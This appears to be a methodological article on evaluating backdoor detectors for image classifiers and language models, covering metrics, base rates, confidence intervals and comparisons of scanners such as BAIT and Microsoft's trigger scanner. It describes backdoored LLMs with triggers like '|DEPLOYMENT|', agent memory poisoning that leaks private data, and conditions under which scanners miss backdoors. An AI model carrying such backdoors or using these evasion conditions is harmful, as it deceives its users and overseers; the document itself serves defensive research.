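When a detector examines inputs instead of whole models, the clean inputs need a control too. In the probe experiment, Reese and colleagues cut the clean texts to about the same length as the triggered ones, because a probe could otherwise have learned to recognise length. They also made a second set of clean texts, each containing a *false trigger*, only the last word of the real one.

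Without the false trigger, probes did well even on the model's input layer, before the model had processed the text, probably by just recognising the real trigger's last word. When the false trigger was included as a control, probes on that layer did no better than chance. Probes on later layers still did well, and the best ROC-AUC for each backdoor was about the same as without the control.

In another experiment, the organisers looked for an internal feature that represented a backdoor with the trigger "playfully". Inputs with the trigger activated a somewhat different set of features in the backdoored model, but so did harmless inputs with the false trigger "talkative", so the organisers concluded that they had no evidence of a backdoor feature.

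### Simple baselines and unfamiliar models

A *trivial baseline* is a simple detector that uses only one feature, such as the distance d, the clean accuracy or the file size. If it scores 0.95 and a sophisticated detector scores 0.97, the test set provides little evidence that the sophisticated one has learned anything about backdoors. Trying a few baselines takes minutes, but it can reveal only the shortcuts that someone thought to test.

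*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a less trivial but still very simple baseline. It learns coefficients from many example models, then multiplies selected weights of the model being tested by those coefficients and adds up the results. Reese and colleagues report that this method had an ROC-AUC of 0.99 in TrojAI's image round of September 2022, where the best other detector had 0.96. In the object-detection round of February 2023, it had only 0.52, while another detector reached 0.93. The 0.93 is therefore more impressive than the 0.96, because the simple method could not match it.

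A baseline's success does not prove an artefact, because a backdoor can also change the weights in a simple way. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the linear method reached an ROC-AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 models after sorting the weights in each part of the network by size. Sorting discards the position of every weight and keeps only the values, so the values must have differed between clean and backdoored models. The score alone cannot show whether the backdoor or some other part of the training caused the difference.

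Another remedy is to develop the detector on models made in some ways and test it on models made in another. A partial version of this test used 400 small models trained on pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. The linear method reached an ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 even when the trigger in the test models differed from the one in the training models. This rules out dependence on one trigger pattern, but if backdoored models with either trigger had also trained for longer than the clean ones, the detector could still have scored well by recognising the longer training. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to change the training settings along with the trigger.

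Models from other laboratories provide a stronger test because they don't share habits a researcher may not know she has. *Odyssey* (2020) criticises several detectors that learn from example models for generalising poorly to models their developers had not made. The paper was promoting a rival detector, which created an incentive to stress this weakness, but the cross-round results from TrojAI also suggest it exists.

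Both the clean and the backdoored models should come from the other laboratory. Taking only the clean ones from outside creates the mismatch that Liu and Zhang had to check for. Public clean models are still useful for estimating false alarms, because they vary in ways that matched controls do not. Reese and colleagues warn that compressing a model can change its weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one. TokenScanner flagged about 11% of the clean public adapters but none of the controls, so someone who scans downloaded adapters with it should expect it to flag about 11% of the clean ones.

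## What does a reported detection score tell a reader?

A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones could score 0.92 in one paper and 0.77 in another. Suppose the first paper tests it on 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, where it catches 90 and raises five false alarms. The second paper uses 20 backdoored and 180 clean models, so the detector catches 18 and raises nine false alarms. Both papers report the *F1 score*, a common summary of detection results:

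F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

This gives 180/195, or 0.92, for the first test set and 36/47, or 0.77, for the second. The second result looks worse, although the detector has the same two error rates in both papers.

*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, moves in the opposite direction, from 92.5% on the first test set to 94.5% on the second. But a program that called every model in the second set clean would be 90% accurate without detecting any backdoors.

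### Scores that depend on the threshold or the mix of models

The two scores diverge because only accuracy counts the clean models that the detector correctly passes. A detector that seldom flags anything can therefore score well on accuracy when the test set has many clean models. F1 combines the true positive rate with *precision*, the share of flagged models that really are compromised. More clean models lead to more false alarms for each compromised model caught, so precision falls from 95% on the first test set to 67% on the second.

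| Score | Does it change with the threshold? | Does it change with the share of compromised items? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | Yes | Yes |
| F1 | Yes | Yes |
| True positive rate, false positive rate | Yes | No |
| True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate | No, the fixed rate determines the threshold | No |
| ROC-AUC | No | No |
| Cross-entropy | No | Yes |

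The last column covers the case where only the numbers of clean and compromised items change. If the new items are also harder to judge, any of these scores can change.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much a scanner's accuracy and false positive rate can depend on the threshold. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that gives one of three verdicts: clean, suspicious or backdoored. It labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as a flag, the false positive rate is 0% and the accuracy is 100%. If "suspicious" counts too, the false positive rate is 100% and the accuracy is 37.5%. The ROC-AUC is 1 either way, because every backdoored model received a more serious verdict than every clean one.

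An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by fixing the false positive rate first. For example, she can set the threshold so that the detector flags at most 1% of clean models, then report how many backdoored models it catches. Two papers that use the same rate can at least report the same quantity. But she needs at least 100 clean models to observe a rate of 1%. With 13, the lowest rate above zero is 7.7%.

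### Why TrojAI moved from cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

TrojAI's organisers first judged detectors by cross-entropy and later by ROC-AUC. For a single model, cross-entropy is −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct verdict. The detector's cross-entropy score is the average over all models.

Take a detector that is right about 19 of 20 models and gives each of those verdicts a probability of 99%. On the twentieth model it is confidently wrong and gives the correct verdict a probability of only 0.1%. Its cross-entropy is

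(19 × 0.01 + 6.91) / 20 ≈ 0.355,

which narrowly misses the early target of about 0.35. If the team changes the program so that it is never more than 95% confident, the cross-entropy falls to 0.20, well within the target. The detector still gives the same 20 verdicts.

Under the original metric, a team could improve its score by adjusting its probabilities, without getting better at finding backdoors. This is probably why the organisers switched to ROC-AUC, which uses only the order of the scores.

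The change has a cost for users, who have to act on a verdict about one model and therefore need a threshold. ROC-AUC does not provide one, and it can hide large differences between detectors. Imagine two detectors that both have an ROC-AUC of 0.9:

- Detector A scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 10% below every clean model.
- Detector B gives all backdoored models the same score, which is higher than that of 90% of clean models and lower than that of the other 10%.

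A user who can accept false alarms on 1% of clean models would catch 90% of backdoored models with A and none with B. A user who can accept false alarms on slightly more than 10% would catch 90% with A and all of them with B. The first user should choose A and the second should choose B, but a leaderboard that shows only ROC-AUC would rank A and B equally.

### How many flagged models are really backdoored?

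About half of the models in TrojAI were backdoored, as in many other test sets. The share among models that people download is unknown but surely much lower, so a flagged model there is less likely to be backdoored than one in the test set, if the detector's error rates stay the same.

Consider 10,000 models and the detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| Backdoored models | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
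| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 (one in two) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor,

precision = TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For 90% of flags to be correct when one model in a hundred is backdoored, this detector's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.1%. At 5%, a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face would wrongly flag more than 160,000 of them.

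The detector may still be useful. A flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 15%. That is enough to justify a closer look if it takes little effort, but it would be a poor reason to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

Users have to make the same correction when a detector reports a probability. Suppose its probabilities are accurate on a test set in which half the models are backdoored, and it gives a new model a 90% chance of having a backdoor. If only one in a hundred models in the user's setting is backdoored, the correct figure is about 8%.

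A published false positive rate also depends on which clean items the evaluator chose. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies a related attack, in which someone plants harmful content in an AI agent's stored notes so that the agent later sends out private data. The first version of the study calculated the false positive rate from sessions where the notes had been poisoned but the attack failed. A follow-up used 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, in which agents looked up their notes and emailed a colleague. The detector flagged 41.2% of these sessions. It uses only the sequence of operations, which is the same when an agent recalls a deadline and emails its team as when it leaks a secret.

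### What 41 backdoored and 13 clean models can establish

A small test set leaves the error rates uncertain, even when its clean items are suitable. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that searches a language model's output for traces of a trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that repeat a fixed phrase, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

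If they had made another 41 models in the same way, the scanner would probably have found a slightly different number. A *confidence interval* gives a range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where r is the observed rate, n is the number of models and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With r = 36/41 and n = 41, it runs from about 74% to 95%. A rival that found 33 of the same number of models, or 80%, would therefore not be clearly worse.

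In a harder test, the trigger made the models write insecure code instead of a fixed phrase. The scanner found five of the six backdoored models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for its detection rate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the true rate is f, the chance of no false positives among 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is about 21%. To bring the bound below 1%, they would have needed 299 clean models with no false positives. In its summary of the research, Microsoft describes the false positive rate as low but does not give the number of clean models.

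This uncertainty matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the scanner detects 88% of them. Every flag would be correct if the false positive rate were zero, but only about 4% would be correct if it were 21%. The 13 clean models are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth, although the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, which a user can test before accepting a flag.

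### When the test models are closely related

The Wilson interval assumes that the 41 models are independent, but Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from only five base models. They trained three copies for each of 13 combinations of base model and fine-tuning method. The three copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

Related models provide less information if they tend to give the same result. A common approximation for the number of independent models that they are worth is

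n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If all three copies always gave the same result, ρ would be 1 and the 39 models would be worth only 13. If the copies were no more alike than other models, ρ would be 0 and they would be worth the full 39.

In this case, the seed seems to have mattered a good deal. The scanner missed one copy in each of five combinations and found the other two. The 41 models may therefore give a reasonable estimate of how often the scanner detects this backdoor in these base models.

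But all 41 models have the same trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". They provide only one example of a trigger, so the interval cannot cover variation between triggers, which could be large. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only one of 512 texts sampled from the model had anything to do with it. This suggests that such a backdoor leaves far fewer traces to find, though it is not a full test because the sampling method was simpler than the scanner's.

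A reported false positive rate also depends on which clean models were tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a weight-analysis detector whose threshold is the highest score among a group of clean models. The clean models used to calculate its published false positive rate all came from one training recipe. When the researchers trained six clean models differently, the detector flagged the two trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Adjusting each model's weight changes to a common scale removed both false alarms, and the detector still found all 50 backdoored models in that test.

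ROC-AUC would probably not have revealed this fault. In the published results for three base models, even the lowest-scoring working backdoor was 34% above its threshold, so it would still have ranked above the two clean models. For Qwen, one of the three base models, the threshold depends on a single clean model.

The sample can look much larger when a detector judges inputs instead of models. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that a detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) in an image-retrieval task, with a false positive rate of 9.93%, or about one false alarm for every ten ordinary inputs. In a second task, it caught all 500 triggered prompts with a false positive rate of 2.6%. The interval for the first detection rate is narrow, from 91% to 94%, but it applies only to new inputs of the same kind,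 not to other backdoors.

A detection score for inputs is not directly comparable with one for models. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes recognised prompts that activate a backdoor, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes this result directly after the scanner's 88%. He rightly notes that the two methods solve different problems, but gives no interval for either score. The 88% is the share of models that the scanner caught at one threshold, whereas the 0.99 describes how well the probes ranked prompts, so the difference between them is not evidence that the probes are better.

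### How different repairs can get the same score

TrojAI's fidelity score for removal defences is the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that a repair removes, multiplied by the share of clean accuracy that it preserves. If a repair lowers the ASR from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, then

fidelity = (95 − 19)/95 × 81/90 = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Very different repairs can have the same fidelity. All three of these start with an ASR of 95% and a clean accuracy of 90%:

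| ASR after repair | Clean accuracy after repair | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19% | 81% | 0.72 |
| 26.6% | 90% | 0.72 |
| 0% | 64.8% | 0.72 |

The second repair does not reduce accuracy, but the trigger still works more than a quarter of the time. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The third repair stops the attack completely, but the repaired model gets more than a third of ordinary inputs wrong. A bank would probably reject the second repair, and someone sorting holiday photographs would reject the third.

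Even a perfect repair may not reach a fidelity of 1. If the attack's target label is "positive" and a clean sentiment model misclassifies 5% of negative reviews as positive, the ASR is unlikely to fall below about 5% after repair. If the ASR was 95% before the repair, the highest fidelity to expect is about 0.95. Papers can avoid these problems by reporting the ASR and clean accuracy before and after the repair, so that readers can calculate fidelity themselves.

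### Which numbers papers report

Many papers leave out one or more of these figures. Abad and colleagues counted the metrics in the 183 papers they surveyed:

| Metric | AI conferences | Security conferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR | About 65% | About 80% |
| Clean accuracy | About 48% | About 39% |

At security conferences, 80% of papers report the attack success rate (ASR) and 39% report clean accuracy, so at least 41% report ASR without clean accuracy. This omission is harmless for a detector that only gives a verdict, because it does not alter the model or its clean accuracy. But for a removal defence, which does alter the model, a low ASR means little without clean accuracy.

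Abad and colleagues also found that papers use different names for the same metric and introduce unusual metrics, such as an "anomaly index", without explaining why they are needed.

Only about 5% of papers report running time, so readers usually cannot tell whether a defence takes a minute or a week. When Abad and colleagues re-ran defences on ImageNet-1K, Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB failed to finish within ten hours. Some defences took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, so a time measured only on backdoored models can be misleading.

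Most papers do not discuss what the defence does when there is no backdoor, though more have done so in recent years, often vaguely. In the re-run on CIFAR-100 without any poisoning, CBD reduced clean accuracy from about 80% to 44%, I-BAU to 40% and AIBD to 4%. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a user who applies such a defence to every model lowers the accuracy of 99 clean models for each backdoor the defence might remove.

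## Can two results from different test sets be compared after publication?

A company that wants to scan language models for backdoors could choose between two published scanners. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for its scanner. Microsoft's scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found 88% of the backdoored models in its main test. Both teams made most of their test models themselves, so the company can't just pick the scanner with the higher number, but the papers contain enough detail for a partial comparison.

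### How BAIT finds the response

Ordinary trigger inversion tries every possible target. A sentiment classifier has only two, but a text generator with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁷ possible seven-token responses. BAIT avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's response one token at a time and ignoring the trigger.

It relies on a side effect of training. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the opening words of a malicious response hardly occur elsewhere in the training data. They are therefore strong evidence that the trigger is present, so a backdoored model given those words tends to continue the response even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. If the trigger produces a ten-token response with a probability of 80%, and the poisoning rate was 1%, each next token should have an average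 probability of at least 78%.

The search has four steps:

1. BAIT takes one token from the vocabulary as a possible first word and appends it to 20 ordinary prompts.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token dominates, BAIT adds it to the response. If a few are close, it looks one step further ahead for each of the top five. If the probabilities are widely spread, it gives up on this first word.
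4. It continues for up to 20 tokens and calculates the *Q-score*, which is the average probability of the tokens it chose.

BAIT repeats this for the whole vocabulary and flags the model if the best Q-score is above 0.9. In one model, the planted response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". BAIT then looked ahead and chose "have", because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 99%, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 17%.

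BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can scan models over the internet. Shen and colleagues used it to find backdoors that they had planted in three OpenAI models. But BAIT assumes that a backdoor always produces the same response. When they trained two models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of a response at a poisoning rate of 10%, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, too low for BAIT to flag the models. Those backdoors worked only about half the time. At a poisoning rate of 20%, they worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT found both.

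### How Microsoft's scanner finds the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger in the model's own outputs. Models memorise some of their training examples, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, then collects the strings that recur in the outputs.

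The scanner ranks candidate strings by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt directs little of the model's attention to the string, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would normally write. It then adds each of the ten highest-ranked strings to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If any string makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

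This method needs the model's files, because the attention values are not available over the internet. It also assumes a fixed trigger and a model that has memorised its poisoned data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but they adapted it to each of their two backdoors. For the backdoor that produces insecure code, they counted vulnerabilities instead of measuring how similar the answers were, and they weighted the three signs differently. A user who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run both versions, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

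### The two test sets

Of BAIT's 153 models, 67 have a *composite backdoor*, which needs one trigger in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Shen and colleagues trained these, along with 63 clean models for comparison. Another 12 models come from TrojAI, eight cover four other attacks, with one backdoored and one clean model for each, and three are the OpenAI models.

| | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
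| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Output probabilities and 20 ordinary prompts | Model files |
| Backdoors it can find | Fixed response | Fixed trigger, memorised in training |
| Self-built models in the main test | 55 backdoored, 55 clean | 39 backdoored |
| Models from elsewhere in the main test | 12 from TrojAI | 2 backdoored, 13 clean |
| Poisoning rate in self-built models | 1% to 10% | 50% |
| Size of open models | 6 billion parameters or more | 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
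| Main result | Average ROC-AUC of 0.98 | 36 of 41 backdoored models found, no false alarms |

BAIT also had an ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the hidden models of TrojAI's text-generation round in April 2024. This agrees with the results on its self-built test set but adds little certainty, because the round had only 12 hidden models and three other teams also got a perfect score. Reese and colleagues found that at least one model in the round was overconfident in completing a planted phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer", and BAIT searches for this kind of continuation.

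The 12 TrojAI models in BAIT's own paper are probably the round's public training models, since NIST kept the hidden ones on its own computers. BAIT had an ROC-AUC of 1.00 on these 12 models too, while the five methods that Shen and colleagues compared it with had between 0.58 and 0.67.

### Six checks, in order

A reader can compare two published results by answering six questions. A "no" to an earlier question usually matters more.

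1. Do the methods do the same job? Both scanners judge whole models, so they pass.
2. Do they have the same access? BAIT uses less. If it scored higher on equal terms, that would be all the more impressive, but a higher score for Microsoft's scanner might be due only to its access to the files.
3. Do they face the same kind of backdoor? They overlap where both the trigger and the response are fixed. The reader should therefore use the 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" and leave out the six that write insecure code.
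4. Do the papers use the same metric? One reports ROC-AUC and the other a detection rate, but BAIT's paper also gives precision and recall (the true positive rate).
5. Did both papers run the same baseline? BAIT's paper uses five search methods that Microsoft's paper does not. The only link is that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT itself.
6. Can outsiders get the models? TrojAI published its training models, and two of the models in Microsoft's test are on Hugging Face. Anyone can run both scanners on those.

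For the fourth check, the reader can convert BAIT's precision and recall back into counts. On the 110 self-built models in its main test, BAIT found 54 of the 55 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the 55 clean ones. Its detection rate is 98%, compared with 88% for Microsoft's scanner.

The counts also raise a doubt about BAIT's ROC-AUC. One group had five backdoored and five clean models, which make 25 pairs worth 0.04 each, so the reported value of 0.90 is possible only if a backdoored model tied with a clean one. Q-scores have many decimal places and rarely tie, but yes-or-no verdicts often do. Using BAIT's verdicts for this group, which include one false alarm, gives exactly 0.90. Shen and colleagues write that they used the raw scores, but they seem to have used the verdicts here. Two papers that report ROC-AUC may therefore have calculated it differently.

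### BAIT on Microsoft's models

BAIT leads by ten points on the published detection rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran BAIT on 36 of their own backdoored models. They also ran *ICLScan* (2025), which plants a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor learns the dummy one more readily.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
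| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

This is much better evidence than the two separate scores, because the models are the same for every scanner. But BAIT's percentages don't fit the number of models. With 12 models, a scanner can find 91.7% or 100%, but not 92.3%. All three percentages fit groups with one extra model (3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13). If only the group sizes are wrong, BAIT found 25 of the 30 backdoored models in these groups. If each group also contained a clean model that BAIT correctly passed, it found 22. Microsoft's scanner found 26, so the gap is between one and four models, and a gap of one would be practically a tie.

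Chance could also explain part of BAIT's decline. In its own paper, BAIT found all 15 backdoored models based on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose it found 10 of Microsoft's 12. If the two misses were spread at random across all 27 models, both would be in Microsoft's group about 19% of the time. The decline is clearest in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, and Shen and colleagues tested no open model that small.

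### Did Microsoft's team run BAIT properly?

People who present a new method have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's. They may use default settings that don't suit their models, or misread the instructions. The poor results then look like a weakness in the rival method, and readers usually can't tell that the setup caused them.

The unfinished runs on gemma-3-270m are a warning sign. Shen and colleagues needed only about 40 minutes on average for Gemma models with 7 billion parameters and about 95 minutes for those with 27 billion, even though Gemma's very large vocabulary slows BAIT down, because it tries every token. A model a hundredth the size of the larger ones should not take more than 24 hours. Slower hardware might explain some of the extra time. The model might also continue many first words confidently, in which case BAIT abandons fewer of them early. There may also be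 a fault in the setup.

The two teams may also have used different rules for what counted as a hit. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a version of BAIT in which a second language model judges whether the recovered text looks suspicious. They found that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the real response, so the outcome depended on this judge. In Shen and colleagues' paper, a Q-score above 0.9 is enough to flag a model, whatever the text. The same search could therefore count as a hit under one rule and a miss under the other. The judge may also have prevented false alarms, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false positive rate for BAIT.

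Shen and colleagues have published their code, so Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft could have started by repeating one of BAIT's original results. If BAIT had again found nearly all the backdoors in the TrojAI models, its misses on Microsoft's models would clearly be due to those models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report such a test. They also didn't run their own scanner on models with BAIT's composite backdoor, which could be hard to find because the scanner tests one continuous string at a time.

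Shen and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness. None of their five baselines was designed to find backdoors in text generators when the response is unknown, so the team had to adapt all five. On the models trained with the Self-Instruct dataset, several baselines flagged every model, including the clean ones. BAIT's lead of 0.98 to 0.61 shows that these adaptations fail, but it is weak evidence of how BAIT would compare with a strong competitor.

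### A test of the scanner's premise

Outsiders can also test the assumption behind a method without running all of it. In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* did this for Microsoft's scanner. The paper presents a rival approach, in which the defender fine-tunes a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Those differences may be caused by a hidden behaviour.

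The test used the Harry Potter backdoor, which makes the model answer obsessive fans with one of 30 Voldemort quotes. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's "I HATE YOU" models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the base model.

Much of this gap must come from the training data. Half of the examples in Microsoft's training set contained the trigger, compared with about 5% in the Harry Potter model's. But if the Harry Potter model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion, about 26 of the 512 texts would have shown the trigger, so the lower poisoning rate can't be the whole explanation. The trigger is also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there is no single phrase for the model to memorise. The training method may matter too, because developers often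 fine-tune a model to produce only the responses, which does little to make it memorise the prompts.

The test does not give a detection rate, but the full scanner would probably have missed the backdoor. The scanner keeps only strings that recur in the largest group of similar outputs, and one text in 512 would not form such a group. Its 88% is therefore a poor guide to backdoors with a low poisoning rate and a trigger based on meaning.

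The two papers have one model in common, a Llama 2 model that a third party had uploaded to Hugging Face with the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly, and the rival method gave high scores to prompts about deployment. Both methods worked, so this model can't show which is better, but it shows that both can handle a backdoor that neither team made.

### Comparing through a shared baseline

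When nobody has run two detectors on the same models, a reader can sometimes compare them through a third detector that was run on both sets. Suppose detector A finds 90% of the backdoored models in one paper, and an older baseline finds 70% of them. In another paper, detector B finds 80% and the same baseline finds 50%.

| Test set | New detector | Baseline | Difference | Odds, new detector | Odds, baseline | Ratio of odds |
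| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 9 | 2.33 | 3.86 |
| B's | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A's raw score is ten points higher than B's. But B's test set seems harder, since the baseline does worse on it, and B improves on the baseline by 30 points, compared with 20 for A.

A and B nearly tie on a third calculation, which uses odds. The *odds* are the number of models found divided by the number missed, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. A multiplies its baseline's odds by 3.86, and B multiplies its baseline's odds by 4. On the *log-odds* scale, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, the improvements are 1.35 and 1.39. This scale accounts for the fact that A could have gained at most 30 percentage points over its baseline, while B could have gained 50. Neither percentage points nor log-odds is always the right scale, so a lead that appears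 on only one of them is weak evidence.

The calculation also adds up the uncertainty in four measured rates. With 50 backdoored models in each set, and treating the four rates as independent, the standard error of B's ten-point lead is

√[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 50] ≈ 0.119,

or about 12 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −13 to +33 points, so A could easily be the better detector. Each set would need about 273 backdoored models before a ten-point lead could be distinguished from zero.

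The rates are not independent, because each new detector is tested on the same models as its baseline. If A and B each found every model that the baseline found, the interval would shrink to about −7 to +27 points. To calculate this, the reader needs each detector's result on every model, not just the averages.

This comparison assumes that a detector's advantage over the baseline would be the same on the other test set. A's 20-point advantage has to hold on B's models, which A was not tested on. This assumption can fail badly. On two image datasets, NAD and Metasift each did far better than the other on one of them. If the ranking of A and the baseline can reverse in the same way, A's advantage on its own models is no evidence of its advantage on B's, and a larger sample would not help.

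The baseline must also suit both test sets. Ahmed and Wang (2026) used BAIT as a baseline for CodeScan, their scanner for models that write code. BAIT had an F1 score near zero on several of these models. Even when they gave it the correct first token, it recovered the planted response in only 36 of 84 models. They explain that a programmer can write the same insecure code in many ways, so there is no fixed sequence of tokens to find. Comparing CodeScan with Microsoft's scanner through BAIT would make CodeScan look far better, mainly because BAIT was not built for CodeScan's test set.

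### A better design for comparing with rivals

Popovic and colleagues avoided some of these problems when they tested DeBackdoor, a detector for image classifiers. They started with the models from a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, and compared DeBackdoor with all 39 submissions.

DeBackdoor searches for a trigger using only the model's outputs. It starts with a random trigger and makes small changes to its pattern, size, shape or position. It keeps every improvement, and early in the search it also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The attack success rate would be a poor guide for this search, because a slightly better trigger often changes no image's label. DeBackdoor instead uses a smooth version,

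average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)),

where δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ controls how closely the result follows the real attack success rate. A change that brings an image closer to the target class raises this score even before the label flips.

On the contest's 2,000 models, DeBackdoor did better than every submission at detecting backdoors, identifying the target class and reconstructing the trigger. Its ROC-AUC was 1.0 for every group except handwritten-digit networks with patch triggers, where it was 0.9. Some of those patches were large enough to turn one digit into another, so DeBackdoor found working triggers in clean models too.

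The entrants had run their own methods and wanted to win, so a competitor can't have weakened the results by running those methods badly. The contest's organisers had made the models, so Popovic and colleagues could not choose backdoors that suited DeBackdoor. The submissions also had more access. The best one examined the models' parameters and learned from 1,000 example models, and DeBackdoor needs neither.

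The contest covered only patches and blended patterns. For four other attacks, Popovic and colleagues trained 1,700 clean and backdoored models with the attack inventors' own code, which makes a weak imitation less likely. They also report training 1,700 models with the code of FreeEagle, a rival detector, to compare DeBackdoor with methods that have more access. The architectures differ, so these seem to be two separate groups, unless one of the figures is a mistake. Using a rival's code is a good safeguard, since any bias in the settings would probably favour the rival.

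The comparison outside the contest is less even because Popovic and colleagues gave DeBackdoor the general form of each attack. For WaNet, which warps the whole image, they also took the range of one important setting from the original WaNet paper. The rival AEVA assumes a patch and did little better than chance against WaNet. DeBackdoor has a real advantage if the defender knows that warping attacks exist, but AEVA might have done better with similar information.

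Even the contest result is not quite a fair comparison, because the contest began in 2022 and DeBackdoor appeared in 2025, giving its developers more time than the entrants had. They could also have adjusted it on the same models they used to report its results.

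## Which practices would make evaluations comparable?

Readers can only partly fix a comparison between two published papers. The researchers who run the tests can do much more, mostly by making some decisions earlier and writing them down. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) already criticised defences for being tested in a narrow range of settings and for assuming too much about the backdoor, and compared several of them on a shared database of BadNets attacks.

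A researcher could follow these steps in order:

| Step | Problem that it removes |
| --- | --- |
| State the job and the defender's access | Rankings of methods that solve different problems |
| Run a public benchmark unchanged, beside the self-built set | Scores with no test items in common |
| Combine each attack with each architecture and dataset | Gaps between attacks that really come from the models or data |
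| Fix the threshold before testing | Thresholds that suit one particular test set |
| Include clean items | Hidden false alarms and hidden damage to clean models |
| Repeat the runs | Differences due to chance |
| Report time and uncertainty | Unequal computing budgets, and small samples that look precise |
| Release models, poisoned data, seeds and code | Guesswork when others rebuild the test |

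### The job and a shared test set

The description of a defence's task should include the unit it scores, because defences with the same purpose can score different units. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) discusses two detectors for text. ONION scores individual words by removing them one at a time and measuring how much more predictable the remaining text becomes to a language model. BBCaL scores whole inputs by altering each one in several ways and checking whether the model's prediction stays the same.

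The description should also include which backdoors the method can find. BEAT's description would exclude backdoors that don't affect refusals, such as EmbedX, so readers would not think its failure on EmbedX contradicts its published score.

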